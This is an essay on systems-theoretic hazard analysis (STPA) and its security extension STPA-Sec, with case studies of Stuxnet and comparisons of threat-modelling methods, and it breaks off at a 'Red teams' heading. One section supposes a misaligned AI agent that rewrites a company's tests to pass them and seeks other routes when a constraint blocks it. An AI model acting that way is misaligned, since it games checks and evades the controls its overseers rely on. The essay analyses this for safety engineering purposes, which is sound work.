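# STPA-Sec and the adversary inside the system: security extensions of systems-theoretic hazard analysis

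## Hazard analysis as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that looks for the causes of accidents before they happen. Most other methods start from parts that might break, but an analyst using STPA starts from commands, asking who or what gives them, on what information, and when a command, or the lack of one, would do harm. Engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defence and car making. Since March 2025 it has had a cross-industry standard, SAE J3307, which practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years writing (Vernacchia, 2025, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*). STPA-Sec extends the analysis to people who attack the system.

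### When nothing breaks

The older approach treats an accident as a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate it in their STPA handbook with a tank that explodes. Moisture corrodes and weakens the metal, the tank bursts at a certain operating pressure, and the fragments injure people or damage equipment. Engineers can look for a remedy at each link, such as thicker metal or a barrier around the tank. If they know the probability of each event, they can combine these to estimate the probability of the whole chain.

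Calculating a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts works well for simple electromechanical equipment. But the calculation is valid only if the parts fail at random, so that each has a failure rate, and behave the same way together as they do alone. Software and people don't fail at random. In a plant full of computers, the parts also affect each other in ways that nobody sees by examining them one at a time.

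A computer in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch chemical reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all settings unchanged and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. It had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

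In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson used this case among others to argue for a different accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is the constraint, a condition that the system must always satisfy. In the reactor, water had to flow whenever catalyst flowed, so the software had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Nothing enforced this constraint. Under STAMP, a loss (any outcome the stakeholders find unacceptable) occurs when a system's controls don't enforce its constraints. A broken part can cause this, so STAMP includes the chain of failures as a special case.

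The change of model also changes what investigators look for. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to take the approach named Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which stood for a different radio beacon near Bogotá. Both events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations that link them, including a hurried pilot, a chart that disagreed with the computer's database, poor airline training and the absence of a worldwide standard for such databases. Any one of these completes the chain of events, so an investigator who needs only one can stop at the pilot, while finding out which constraints went unenforced, and at what level, requires all seven.

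### Loops and levels

In STAMP, control loops enforce constraints. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, gives commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about its state. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating on or off. An open window is a disturbance, an influence on the process that the controller did not cause and has to correct for.

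The controller uses feedback to update its process model, its picture of the state of the thing it controls, and uses that model to choose the next command. A thermostat's model has one or two variables, while the model in air traffic control is very large and much of it is in people's heads. Engineers call the part in people's heads a mental model. Leveson borrows four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to find out its state.

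Many software accidents happen because the software's process model does not match reality. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines immediately. The legs shook when they unfolded, and the highly sensitive sensors signalled a touchdown. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. The process model now showed that the spacecraft had landed, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, which would have been the correct command after a real touchdown.

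Control loops also stack. An airliner's automation controls the brakes and engines, the flight crew controls the automation, and air traffic control instructs the crew. The airline, the regulator and the legislature are higher still. The diagram of these levels is called the control structure. Commands run down it and feedback runs up, and a controller's height in it shows its authority.

An explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014 shows why the analysis should include the upper levels. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone there believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this belief, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Gas built up. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure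 then rose faster than the relief devices could release it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that these protections worked as their designers intended until the vessels gave way. At the higher levels, operators without the necessary experience had written the start-up instructions, no safety expert had reviewed them, and government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

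An arrow from one box down to another in these diagrams means that a channel for commands exists or will exist, not that the lower box obeys. Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and they add that disobedience is sometimes desirable, as when a pilot keeps the aircraft safe by ignoring an instruction from the ground.

### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is a theory of why losses happen, and STPA is the procedure for applying it to a system before any loss occurs. The handbook's running example is the wheel brakes of an airliner.

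The stakeholders first name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. For the brakes, one hazard is that the aircraft decelerates too little after landing.

The definition is stricter than everyday usage. A storm or a mountain is not a hazard in this sense, because both lie outside the system and its designers can't change them. The hazard is that the storm damages the aircraft, or that the aircraft flies too close to the mountain, which design and operating rules can prevent. For the same reason, Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. Under the "worst-case" clause, a cloud of toxic gas escaping from a plant is a hazard even when the wind carries it away from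 the town, because on another day it wouldn't. Finally, a hazard has to be a state that nobody wants. An aircraft in flight could crash, but being in flight is not a hazard, because an airline needs its aircraft to fly.

Turning each hazard around gives a constraint: the aircraft must decelerate at a sufficient rate within a set time of landing.

Next the analyst draws the control structure as a set of loops. In the brake example, the flight crew controls a computer, the Brake System Control Unit, which controls the wheel brakes. The crew can arm a function called Autobrake, which brakes automatically after touchdown, or they can brake by hand or switch the computer off. The analyst lists each controller's responsibilities to find out what feedback it needs. To brake on landing, for example, Autobrake has to detect that the aircraft has landed, using signals that include switches that sense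 weight on the wheels.

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It can take four forms.

| How the command is unsafe | Brake example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The crew has armed Autobrake, but it does not brake after landing |
| Given | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown |
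| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Whether braking is unsafe depends on the context, which the analyst must specify. A command of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction, such as braking harder on one side, falls under the second form. Leveson and Thomas call the four forms provably complete, but the claim covers only the ways a command can be wrong, so the analyst must still find the contexts. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to ignore safeguards at this stage. In the first case, the crew could brake manually, but they might not notice the problem in time, and the computer should not behave that way even if they did.

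The last step identifies loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, such as Autobrake failing to brake when it is armed and the aircraft is on the runway. One possibility is that the anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes, briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero, so the computer's process model shows the aircraft as already stopped. Another is that the process model still shows the aircraft in the air. The wheels may hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly to indicate a landing, or a crosswind may leave the air/ground signals in conflict. A sensor may also break.

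Other scenarios start from a correct command. For example, Autobrake commands the brakes, but a leak has lowered the hydraulic pressure, or an earlier command has put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the computer. The same analysis applies to people. A crew might leave a faulty brake computer running because the operating procedures didn't include switching it off when the fault light came on.

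Of the four steps this one depends most on the analyst's imagination, and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, tries to discipline it by sorting scenarios into four classes:

- The controller has correct information and gives the unsafe command anyway.
- The information that reaches the controller is wrong or missing.
- The controller acts safely, but the process receives something else.
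- The process receives nothing unsafe and misbehaves all the same.

By Thomas's account the scheme has turned up scenarios that earlier analyses overlooked in every trial over eight years, many of them MIT theses.

There is less independent evidence for STPA than its wide use suggests. The comparison Leveson relies on most took place at a fertiliser plant, where two teams of experienced analysts examined the same gas-removal system without knowing that it had since had an accident. One team used HAZOP, the chemical industry's established method, which searches for deviations from intended operation. That team recommended 436 actions but missed the valve behaviour that had contributed to the accident, a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found it with less than half the people and less than half the time. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single plant, and Leveson grants that scientific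 comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. The flaw was also an unintentional design mistake, not one introduced by an adversary.

### A component with its own aim

In every scenario in the brake example, the designers, the pilots and the computer all work toward a safe landing, and things go wrong because somebody overlooked something or a controller received a misleading signal. STPA-Sec adds the case where an attacker sends that signal. A misaligned AI agent is a harder case than either an accident or an attacker of this kind.

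An AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards completing a task, for instance by running code, sending messages or operating other software. It is misaligned when the aims that guide its choices differ from those its developers or users intended. Suppose a company wants working software, but training has led its agent to aim at passing the company's tests. The agent might well rewrite the tests, even though no part has broken and no intruder has touched the system.

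STPA treats this agent as a controller like any other, with commands, feedback and a process model. It also meets Ashby's first condition because it has a goal, but that goal is the problem. If a false wheel-speed reading keeps Autobrake off, engineers can correct the reading and the brakes will come on. A misaligned agent may have an accurate process model and still give the unsafe command because the command serves its goal. If a constraint then blocks the command, the agent can look for another way to achieve that goal.

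Thomas's first class, unsafe commands on correct information, lets an analyst represent a misaligned agent. Its possible causes include the end states that a controller is trying to reach, and it allows for responsibilities that the controller develops and changes for itself. It is much less clear whether the rest of the method, which engineers built for disturbances and errors, can handle a component with goals of its own.

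## Why the method's authors say the attacker's intent does not matter

William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson deliberately designed STPA-Sec so that analysts do not consider attackers until the last of STPA's four steps. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), they proposed that a mixed team of security, operations and subject experts should work from the top down to find a system's vulnerable states and keep the system out of them. Joseph Laracy had already extended STAMP to security, but Young and Leveson wanted to change where a security analysis begins. They asked analysts to study the structure that let the system become vulnerable instead of treating the threat as the immediate cause of a loss.

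In her lecture slides *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson credits Young with the argument and concludes that intent is the key difference between safety and security, but that it "usually doesn't matter in prevention".

### One job under two names

Safety engineers normally try to prevent losses that well-meaning people cause by accident, while security engineers try to prevent losses that hostile people cause on purpose. The two groups mostly work apart and use different vocabularies. But a nuclear plant has to produce electricity without releasing radioactivity, and a release exposes people downwind to the same dose whether an operator opened the wrong valve by mistake or a saboteur opened it deliberately.

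Under Leveson's definitions, a loss counts whether or not anyone intended it, so security is part of safety. Security also becomes broader than protecting information, the focus of much security work. A blackout, for example, is a loss even if no intruder has read any files.

Part of this argument is true only by definition. Defining "safety" to include sabotage doesn't show that the measures that prevent accidents also prevent sabotage. Showing that requires further premises about intent and threats.

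Defenders often can't find out what an attacker intended, or whether there was an attacker at all. Suppose a missile crew fires on a friendly aircraft because its process model shows an enemy. A radio link may have dropped out, or the enemy may have fed the crew a false identification, and investigators may never learn which. In either case, the crew can fire while its process model is wrong, and designers can work on that problem without knowing whether anyone intended it.

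Defenders who start from threats must work out who might attack, why, with what skill and against which target, and then put barriers along the most likely path. They control none of these things and know little about them, so if they guess wrong, the barriers may be in the wrong place. A defence against the most capable attackers does not necessarily stop weaker ones, because a simple mistake in the requirements or in an operating procedure can let in an attacker whom nobody took seriously.

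Vulnerable states are fewer than threats, and designers can act on them because they are part of the system. For an airliner's brakes, the hazards Leveson and Thomas list include weak braking on landing and deceleration during takeoff after V1, the point beyond which it is safer to take off than to stop. Anyone who attacks the brakes to crash the aircraft has to bring about a state of this kind, whatever the motive. Designers who block these states therefore also stop attackers they don't know about, including insiders, according to the method's authors. The reasoning holds only for the states on the list, because an attacker can use one the analysts left out.

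### Strategy before tactics

The method's authors describe this change of starting point as a move from tactics to strategy. They define tactics as sensible means to a particular end, such as guarding a network, and strategy as the art of winning an advantage and keeping it. Security specialists have taken much of their language from the military, and tend to see their work as a contest in which clever attackers look for holes and defenders close them. The authors think this view keeps defenders busy with tactics.

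In tactical terms, the theft of customer records is a single event at the end of a chain in which the attacker got through the firewall, got round the encryption and copied the files. Analysts look for the barrier that should have held and recommend a stronger one, which is the same reasoning as in the exploding tank example, with an intruder in place of the moisture.

An analyst who thinks strategically first identifies which services must continue and which outcomes are unacceptable, and considers the means later. For customer records, for example, the analyst might ask who can order their release, on whose authority, and how anyone would notice an improper release. The same questions apply when a careless employee emails the records to the wrong address.

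Working in this order lets the analysis start early, while the design is still easy to change. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a remote pilot whose commands pass through a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite before they reach the drone. The first control structure shows all of this as one arrow labelled with the command, so an analyst can begin before anyone has chosen the network or the satellite. A team that starts from threats needs most of those details first, because attackers break into components such as switches and radio links.

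Top-down work is also easier to check. The analyst expands a short list of losses into longer lists of hazards, unsafe commands and causes, and a reviewer can trace every entry in them back to a loss. This is much harder with a catalogue of several hundred known attacks.

The military comparison fits only in part, because a general planning a campaign studies both the enemy and their own side's weak points, whereas an analyst using STPA-Sec does not consider the enemy until the end.

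### What changes in the procedure

The first three steps are the same as in a safety analysis, except that hazards are called vulnerabilities and unsafe commands may be called "insecure."

Leveson and Thomas add the security questions when the analyst identifies loss scenarios. If a flaw in a controller's decision rules could explain an unsafe command, the analyst asks whether an adversary could have introduced that flaw. If false or missing feedback could explain it, the analyst asks whether an adversary could forge, alter, delay or block the signal.

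In one case from the brake example, the crew has armed Autobrake but the aircraft doesn't slow down after landing. The analyst adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones already identified.

| What goes wrong in the control loop | Accidental cause | Added adversary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel-speed feedback is false | The wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly | An attacker forges a reading that shows the wheels turning too slowly |
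| Feedback arrives late | The filter that cleans up the signal delays it | An attacker floods the system with traffic and delays the signal |
| Feedback never arrives | The link to the brake computer fails | An attacker intercepts the correct reading and blocks it |
| The sensor stops working | The sensor breaks | An attacker cuts its power |
| Autobrake gives the command but the brakes don't come on | An earlier command has put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the computer | An attacker injects the command that selects the alternate mode |

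The added causes fit within Thomas's four classes of scenario. A forged reading is still wrong information reaching the controller, and an injected command is still a case where the controller acts safely but the process receives something else.

Whether one remedy works against both accidents and attacks depends on where it acts. A more reliable sensor helps against breakage but not against a forged signal, and encrypting the signal does nothing for a wheel that is sliding on water. Engineers could instead require Autobrake to compare the wheel speed with the aircraft's inertial measurements, and specify what it must do when a reading is late or missing. These rules respond to the disagreement or the gap, so they work whether a wet runway or an attacker caused it. They fail if an attacker can falsify both measurements at once.

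The attacker's intent matters for remedies that act on one particular cause, but not for remedies that act on the state of the system. The authors in effect advise preferring remedies that act on the state.

### Stuxnet and the speed limiter

Leveson illustrates the advice with Stuxnet, a piece of malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and came to the notice of antivirus researchers in 2010. The plant enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, whose fragile rotors normally turn at 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Her analysis goes from the loss to the remedy in a few lines:

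- **Loss:** damage to the centrifuges.
- **Hazard, or vulnerability:** a centrifuge spins too fast.
- **Constraint:** centrifuges must never spin above their maximum speed.
- **Unsafe control action:** a command to increase speed when the centrifuges are already at the maximum.
- **One possible scenario:** the controller's process model shows a speed below the maximum, through an error or through somebody's deliberate act.
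- **Possible controls:** a mechanical limiter, and an analogue speed gauge.

The limiter works whatever the cause because it responds to the rotor's actual speed, not to commands or any controller's estimate of the speed. The rotor would stop accelerating at the same point whether a programmer had made an arithmetic error, an operator had typed an extra digit, or an enemy had rewritten the software. The analogue gauge similarly protects feedback by showing an operator the real speed without relying on the software. Leveson doesn't explain how an engineer would fit a mechanical limiter to a rotor that turns more than a thousand times a second, so the example illustrates a principle rather than a design.

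Natanz also supports the premise that intent is hard to see. Its outdated IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that the engineers had built a system to isolate the broken ones while the rest kept running. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a reconstruction of the attack, Langner (2013) concludes that the attackers avoided wrecking hundreds of machines at once because that would have given them away. The engineers saw centrifuges break, as they always had. Even now, the damage has only been inferred. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), judged that so many breakages over a fairly short period "could have resulted" from the malware. A limiter would have protected the rotors without anyone needing to know whether malware was the cause.

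### What the malware did to the controllers

In Leveson's scenario, the controller underestimates how fast the centrifuges are spinning and commands them to speed up. Technical studies of the code give a different account.

Each group of 164 centrifuges had a small Siemens controller that set the speed of the motors through frequency converters. These are power supplies that determine how fast a motor turns by the frequency of the current. Langner and the security company Symantec, in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, both found that the malware suspended the controller's legitimate program and ran its own. After about 13 days, once it had recorded enough normal operation, the malware sent the converters a new maximum frequency of 1,410 hertz. This corresponds to 84,600 rpm, the figure Langner gives, and is about a third above normal. Fifteen minutes later it let the legitimate program resume. About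 four weeks after that, it set the frequency to 2 hertz, or 120 rpm, which is nearly a standstill, and then ran the rotors back up to roughly their usual speed. This second sequence took fifty minutes.

No controller misjudged the speed, because the legitimate program was not running and the malware's setting of 1,410 hertz did not depend on a mistaken reading. The closest match in Leveson and Thomas's handbook is a flawed control algorithm that an adversary introduced. In *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, Nourian and Madnick studied Stuxnet with CAST, the STAMP-based method for analysing past losses. They describe the threat as the plant executing the malware's operations instead of the operators'.

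The difference affects which remedies would work. If the controller had acted on a false reading, a second speed sensor might have prevented the damage. At Natanz it would not have helped, because the program that would have used the sensor had stopped. A speed limit stored in the frequency converter would also have failed, since the malware rewrote the maximum frequency setting. Only a limiter that the controller's commands could not change would have worked. The remedy on Leveson's slide is therefore right, and Natanz gives a stronger reason for it than the scenario on the slide does.

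False information did play a part, by misleading the operators. In Symantec's account, the malware recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software during the attack. Langner disputes this for the speed attack. He argues that nothing refreshed the speed values in the controller's memory while the legitimate program was suspended, so a display would have kept showing the last normal ones. On either account, an operator watching a screen had no reason to order a stop, and failing to give a needed command is itself an unsafe control action.

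Here the analogue gauge would have helped. Langner remarks that staff in the hall could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. But a stop order might not have worked, because the malware also blocked a part of the controller's program that Symantec supposes may have handled emergency shutdown. The operators would have needed an independent switch as well as an independent gauge.

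### What a speed limiter misses

A speed limiter would have stopped the runs at 84,600 rpm, but not the one at 120 rpm. An IR-1's rotor vibrates at certain critical speeds below its operating speed and can break whenever it passes through one, so slowing the centrifuge down and starting it up again is dangerous even though it never exceeds its maximum speed.

McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that an earlier version of Stuxnet closed valves in the plant instead of changing the centrifuges' speed. Symantec's dossier had treated the remains of this code in the later version as an unfinished attack. In Langner's reconstruction, the malware shut the valves at both ends of a group of centrifuges, so gas kept flowing in and could not leave. The exhaust valves that should have relieved the pressure also stayed shut, probably because the malware had falsified the pressure sensors'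 calibration and the pressure controllers treated every reading as normal. Meanwhile, the malware fed the plant's own program a looped 21-second recording of ordinary sensor values.

This attack fits the scenario on Leveson's slide much better, because somebody deliberately fed controllers false information about the process and they did not give a command they should have given. But the false information was about pressure, and a speed limiter does not protect against pressure problems.

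Treating one slide as a full analysis would be unfair. An analyst who worked through the four forms of unsafe command would probably have identified "slows the rotors during normal operation" and "does not open the exhaust valve when the pressure is too high". Neither makes a rotor spin too fast. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts who find an unsafe command with no matching hazard may have missed a hazard and should consider adding one. Each new hazard would then need its own safeguard, such as a relief valve that the pressure itself opens.

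These additions require a thorough knowledge of how a centrifuge breaks, but no theory about who is attacking. Langner infers from the way the attackers handled the pressure controllers that they knew the plant's physics and equipment in depth.

Nourian and Madnick point out that an attacker could change the centrifuge's speed but keep it within the safe range, so that the centrifuge survives but doesn't do what the operator ordered. No safeguard against breakage would catch this. They therefore hold that a system can be safe without being secure. Under Leveson's wider definition, this state is a hazard if the stakeholders count badly enriched uranium as a loss, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

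The attacker's intent still has practical consequences. Nourian and Madnick recommend that components authenticate one another, so that the plant accepts only legitimate commands, and that an independent checker compare the reported results with a simulation. Authentication is an ordinary security measure that acts on the cause. Nourian and Madnick already knew how the attack had worked, so their analysis is weak evidence that the method would have uncovered the danger beforehand.

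### What the authors concede

Leveson qualifies the claim with "usually", and the method's authors concede some points to their critics. They accept that intent is a real difference between an accident and an attack, and that it changes the analysis by adding causes a safety engineer would not otherwise look for, such as someone forging the wheel speed in a brake system.

The authors call the adversary's actions a critical consideration and object only to starting the analysis with them. Analysts first identify which states would cause a loss and which commands could bring those states about, so they can then judge which threats deserve attention. Firewalls, encryption and other conventional security measures stay in use, but the authors regard them as tactics that need a strategy to guide them.

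They also concede that nobody can prove an analysis complete. A proof would need a mathematical model of the whole system and of how people will operate it, and no such model exists. The people who carry out the analysis and those who review it can both overlook things.

Tracing each cause to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss, makes it easier to spot a hazard with no causes listed under it, but doesn't help with a hazard that nobody wrote down. A reviewer with only the overspeed analysis of Natanz would have found every line connected, from the damaged centrifuge to the limiter, and no mention of the valves.

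## Why others say the attacker must be described

In the last step of STPA-Sec, an analyst takes a list of unsafe commands and works out what could cause them, including deliberate attacks. This is fairly easy for the aircraft brakes, where a forged wheel-speed reading is an obvious cause. It is harder for an engineer who understands batteries or ballast pumps but has never attacked a network. From 2016 on, engineers who had tried the method on cars, boats and ships reported that it gave them too little help with this step, and most of them extended it.

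### Prompts for imagining an attack

In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) applied the method to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system, which keeps voltage and current within safe limits. They found that the method gave analysts little guidance on identifying intentional causes. It also left out data exchanges that aren't directly involved in controlling the process, and it didn't address confidentiality.

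They added guide words, short prompts that an analyst applies to each part of the control loop, such as "tampered feedback", "injection of manipulated control algorithm" and "intentional congestion of feedback path". A safety engineer who would attribute "delayed feedback" to a slow filter thinks of somebody flooding the network when the prompt is "intentional congestion".

Schmittner and colleagues report that their changes led to better high-level security scenarios, and they tried the improved method on a self-optimising battery management system. The trial was meant to show that the method was feasible, which is easier than showing that it is better than an alternative. Part of their criticism concerns the 2013 version of the method, and Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook does include questions about an adversary at this step.

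Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, argue that the analysis itself should include the attacker's aims and abilities, and that better prompts alone are not enough. They use attack-defence trees, which put the attacker's goal at the root, the ways of reaching it on branches, and defences on the branches they block. The top layer of their tree contains only the attacker's intentions and doesn't mention the system. In the middle layer, the analyst considers how an attacker could pursue each intention by tampering with the controller, the actuator, the controlled process or the sensor. The bottom layer lists weaknesses in actual components. The analyst then narrows the search with a profile of the attacker's skills, from a "script kiddie" to an expert who builds tools.

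Their case was a German steel mill where attackers got in through a phishing email, moved from the plant's general network to its production network, and left the staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. In the STPA part of the analysis, they identified ten unsafe control actions, all involving the order and timing of hot air and cooling water, such as opening the hot air while the water pump is closed. The tree is meant to add how someone would cause these actions. But Altawairqi and Maarek already knew how the attack had happened, as Nourian and Madnick did with Stuxnet, so the case illustrates the technique without testing it.

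The method's developers, however, warn against narrowing the search this way, because the guess about the attacker may be wrong. Altawairqi and Maarek partly accept this and say that a profile shouldn't stop analysts from considering other attackers.

### Losses that pass through no control loop

The complaint about confidentiality is different, because even an imaginative analyst will miss a leak if the diagram doesn't include the information that leaks. In *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2021) give the example of a cooling system and the command "increase the water flow". An analyst asks what happens if the command is missing or comes at the wrong moment. Someone eavesdropping on the command doesn't affect the water, so these questions don't bring up eavesdropping.

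Their version replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions, such as "encrypt", "transmit" and "validate", joined by the data that pass between them. For each function, the analyst asks what happens if it doesn't run, runs under bad conditions or takes too long. They tried this on a toy system that lets a driver lock and unlock a car by smartphone, then analysed the same system with plain STPA-Sec.

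Where STPA-Sec gave the single cause "smartphone's software is modified maliciously", the data-flow version gave three: a bypassed function that still reports success, a forged key in place of the valid one, and an altered algorithm. Conversely, one data-flow cause could match several from STPA-Sec, since registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same channels. The data-flow version shows which piece of processing goes wrong, and STPA-Sec shows which use of the system makes it matter.

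The comparison weakens the complaint that prompted it. Plain STPA-Sec did find a leak, in which the phone registers correctly but the account name and password are exposed, and eavesdropping on the path was among the causes. It found the leak because the analysts had listed leaked information as a vulnerability at the start and had modelled registration as a control action. The same three authors' earlier study of software updates inside vehicles, *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), lists 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios. Only two of the behaviours and three of the scenarios involve leaks. In most of the others, somebody alters, delays or blocks data or algorithms, which an ordinary control loop can represent.

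Friedberg and colleagues addressed a different gap in 2017 with STPA-SafeSec, which they demonstrated on a case from the electricity grid. A single arrow in a control structure can hide the devices that an attacker breaks into. STPA-SafeSec therefore adds a layer of physical components and maps the abstract control structure onto it, so that the analyst can trace a weakness in a device to the command it affects. It also places both security and safety constraints on the control structure, where the analyst can see whether they conflict. Encryption, for instance, might delay a signal that a protective relay needs at once. According to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Pereira and colleagues later combined STPA with NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to assessing threats and vulnerabilities, to look for such conflicts automatically.

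STPA-SafeSec doesn't fully address the complaint about leaks. According to Altawairqi and Maarek, the security causes it adds concern integrity (whether data are correct) and availability (whether they arrive).

### Should the security analysis come first?

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, quantified what STPA-Sec leaves out. Their system was Revolt, a three-metre, 257-kilogram model of a planned autonomous ship. They had analysed it the year before with STPA and STPA-Sec, using the guide words from the battery study, and had come to think that the analysis missed essential threats. Encryption, for example, can seem to affect only the boat's logs and not how it is steered.

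They then combined STPA-Sec with five ways of modelling threats, one at a time, and counted the threats that each one added.

| Added to STPA-Sec | What the analyst draws | Extra threats found |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Data moving between components | 5 |
| Misuse cases | What a hostile user could do with each function | 2 |
| Attack tree | Ways of reaching an attacker's goal | 1 |
| BPMN, a notation for business processes | The sequence of tasks in an operation | 1 |
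| STS-ml, a language for social and technical dependencies | Who relies on whom, and for what information | 0 |

Most of the five threats found using the data flow diagram were missing encryption between parts of the boat. The one found using BPMN was an operator installing a keylogger to steal information about the cargo and the boat's movements.

Their second question was whether to analyse security before safety. They still began with the losses and the control structure, then modelled threats between the second and third steps of STPA. This time they drew data flows that have no direct link to control, such as the boat's 4G connection, and identified four further kinds of traffic that need encryption, including camera images and commands from the remote controller. They recommend modelling threats both before and after the search for unsafe commands.

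It is hard to tell whether the gain came from the order of work, from their already knowing the boat on the second pass, or from the data flow diagram, which the first pass had lacked. They also describe the result as more safety risks, but they list channels to protect. Tampering with those channels could lead to an unsafe command, while only reading the camera images would not.

### STRIDE on a ship

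A general list of attack types existed long before STPA-Sec. In 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE, named for the initials of six kinds of attack. An analyst checks whether each kind could happen at each component of a system or in each exchange between components. The examples below come from a ship's ballast system, which pumps water into and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced.

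| Type of attack | What the attacker does | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone or something else | A false engine controller orders the pump to start |
| Tampering | Alters data or a program | Somebody changes the water-level reading |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Nobody can establish who started the pump |
| Information disclosure | Exposes confidential information | An outsider reads the traffic between the controllers |
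| Denial of service | Uses up what the system needs to run | Commands stop reaching the pump |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those granted | An intruder with administrator rights runs the pump |

Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) applied three methods to the CyberShip system in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*. In CORAS, experts brainstorm about threats and draw diagrams that lead from a threat, through a weakness, to the harm.

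The researchers used STPA-Sec to find 17 ways in which a single command, "start pump", could be unsafe. They then used STRIDE to rate six kinds of attack on the bridge controller, the engine controller and the ballast pump. Spoofing, tampering and denial of service were high risks for both controllers, and elevation of privilege was a high risk for the bridge. No attack on the pump rated high, because it sits behind the other systems. The CORAS diagrams showed how a hacker, a badly trained crew member and a worn part could all cause the same wrong water level.

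Sahay and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec reveals more hazardous situations at the design stage and leads to recommendations that hold whatever the source of an attack. But they object that an analyst using it can learn that a compromised engine controller could start the pump at the wrong time, but not how somebody would compromise the controller. They also criticize it for neglecting confidentiality and for having no threat model, a description of the attacker's aims, abilities and points of entry. They find gaps in the other two methods as well, since STRIDE does not cover accidents and CORAS depends on the experts taking part. By their account, none of the three accounts for the attacker's skill.

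The verdict on STPA-Sec is harsher than the study supports. Several of the 17 entries, such as the engine controller being "compromised because of external hacker", are causes, which Leveson and Thomas would put in the last step. The study goes from unsafe commands to constraints without listing loss scenarios, the step where STPA-Sec deals with attackers. The STRIDE analysis rated information disclosure, the threat to confidentiality, a low risk for all three components, on the grounds that it would neither disturb the ship nor benefit an attacker much.

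### How much the comparisons can show

Much of the comparative evidence for STPA concerns accidents, such as the one at the fertiliser plant. Another study, at MIT, compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guidance on safety assessment, by reworking the example in that document. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), the safety researcher Peter Ladkin accepted that this was a standard way to compare methods but was "wary of overgeneralising the conclusion".

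At least four comparisons deal with security: those of the boat, the digital key and the ship, and Wei and Madnick's study of over-the-air software updates for cars. Wei and Madnick found more hazards with STPA-Sec than with CHASSIS, a method that combines misuse cases with diagrams of the messages components exchange. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) write in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* that CHASSIS was better for following information through its life cycle. Only the ship and software-update studies compare STPA-Sec with a complete method from outside the STPA family.

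None of this evidence is as strong as the blind test by two separate teams at the fertiliser plant. In each of the studies of the boat, the key and the ship, the same researchers applied every method, so they carried what they learned from one into the next. In the boat and key studies, they were also judging an addition of their own. Only the boat study counts the threats that one approach found and another missed.

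Even a careful count of threats can mislead, because it ignores their priority. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats with each method in the time they had, but twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. By that standard, we learn little from five missing encryptions on a model boat until somebody has ranked them.

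### Red teams

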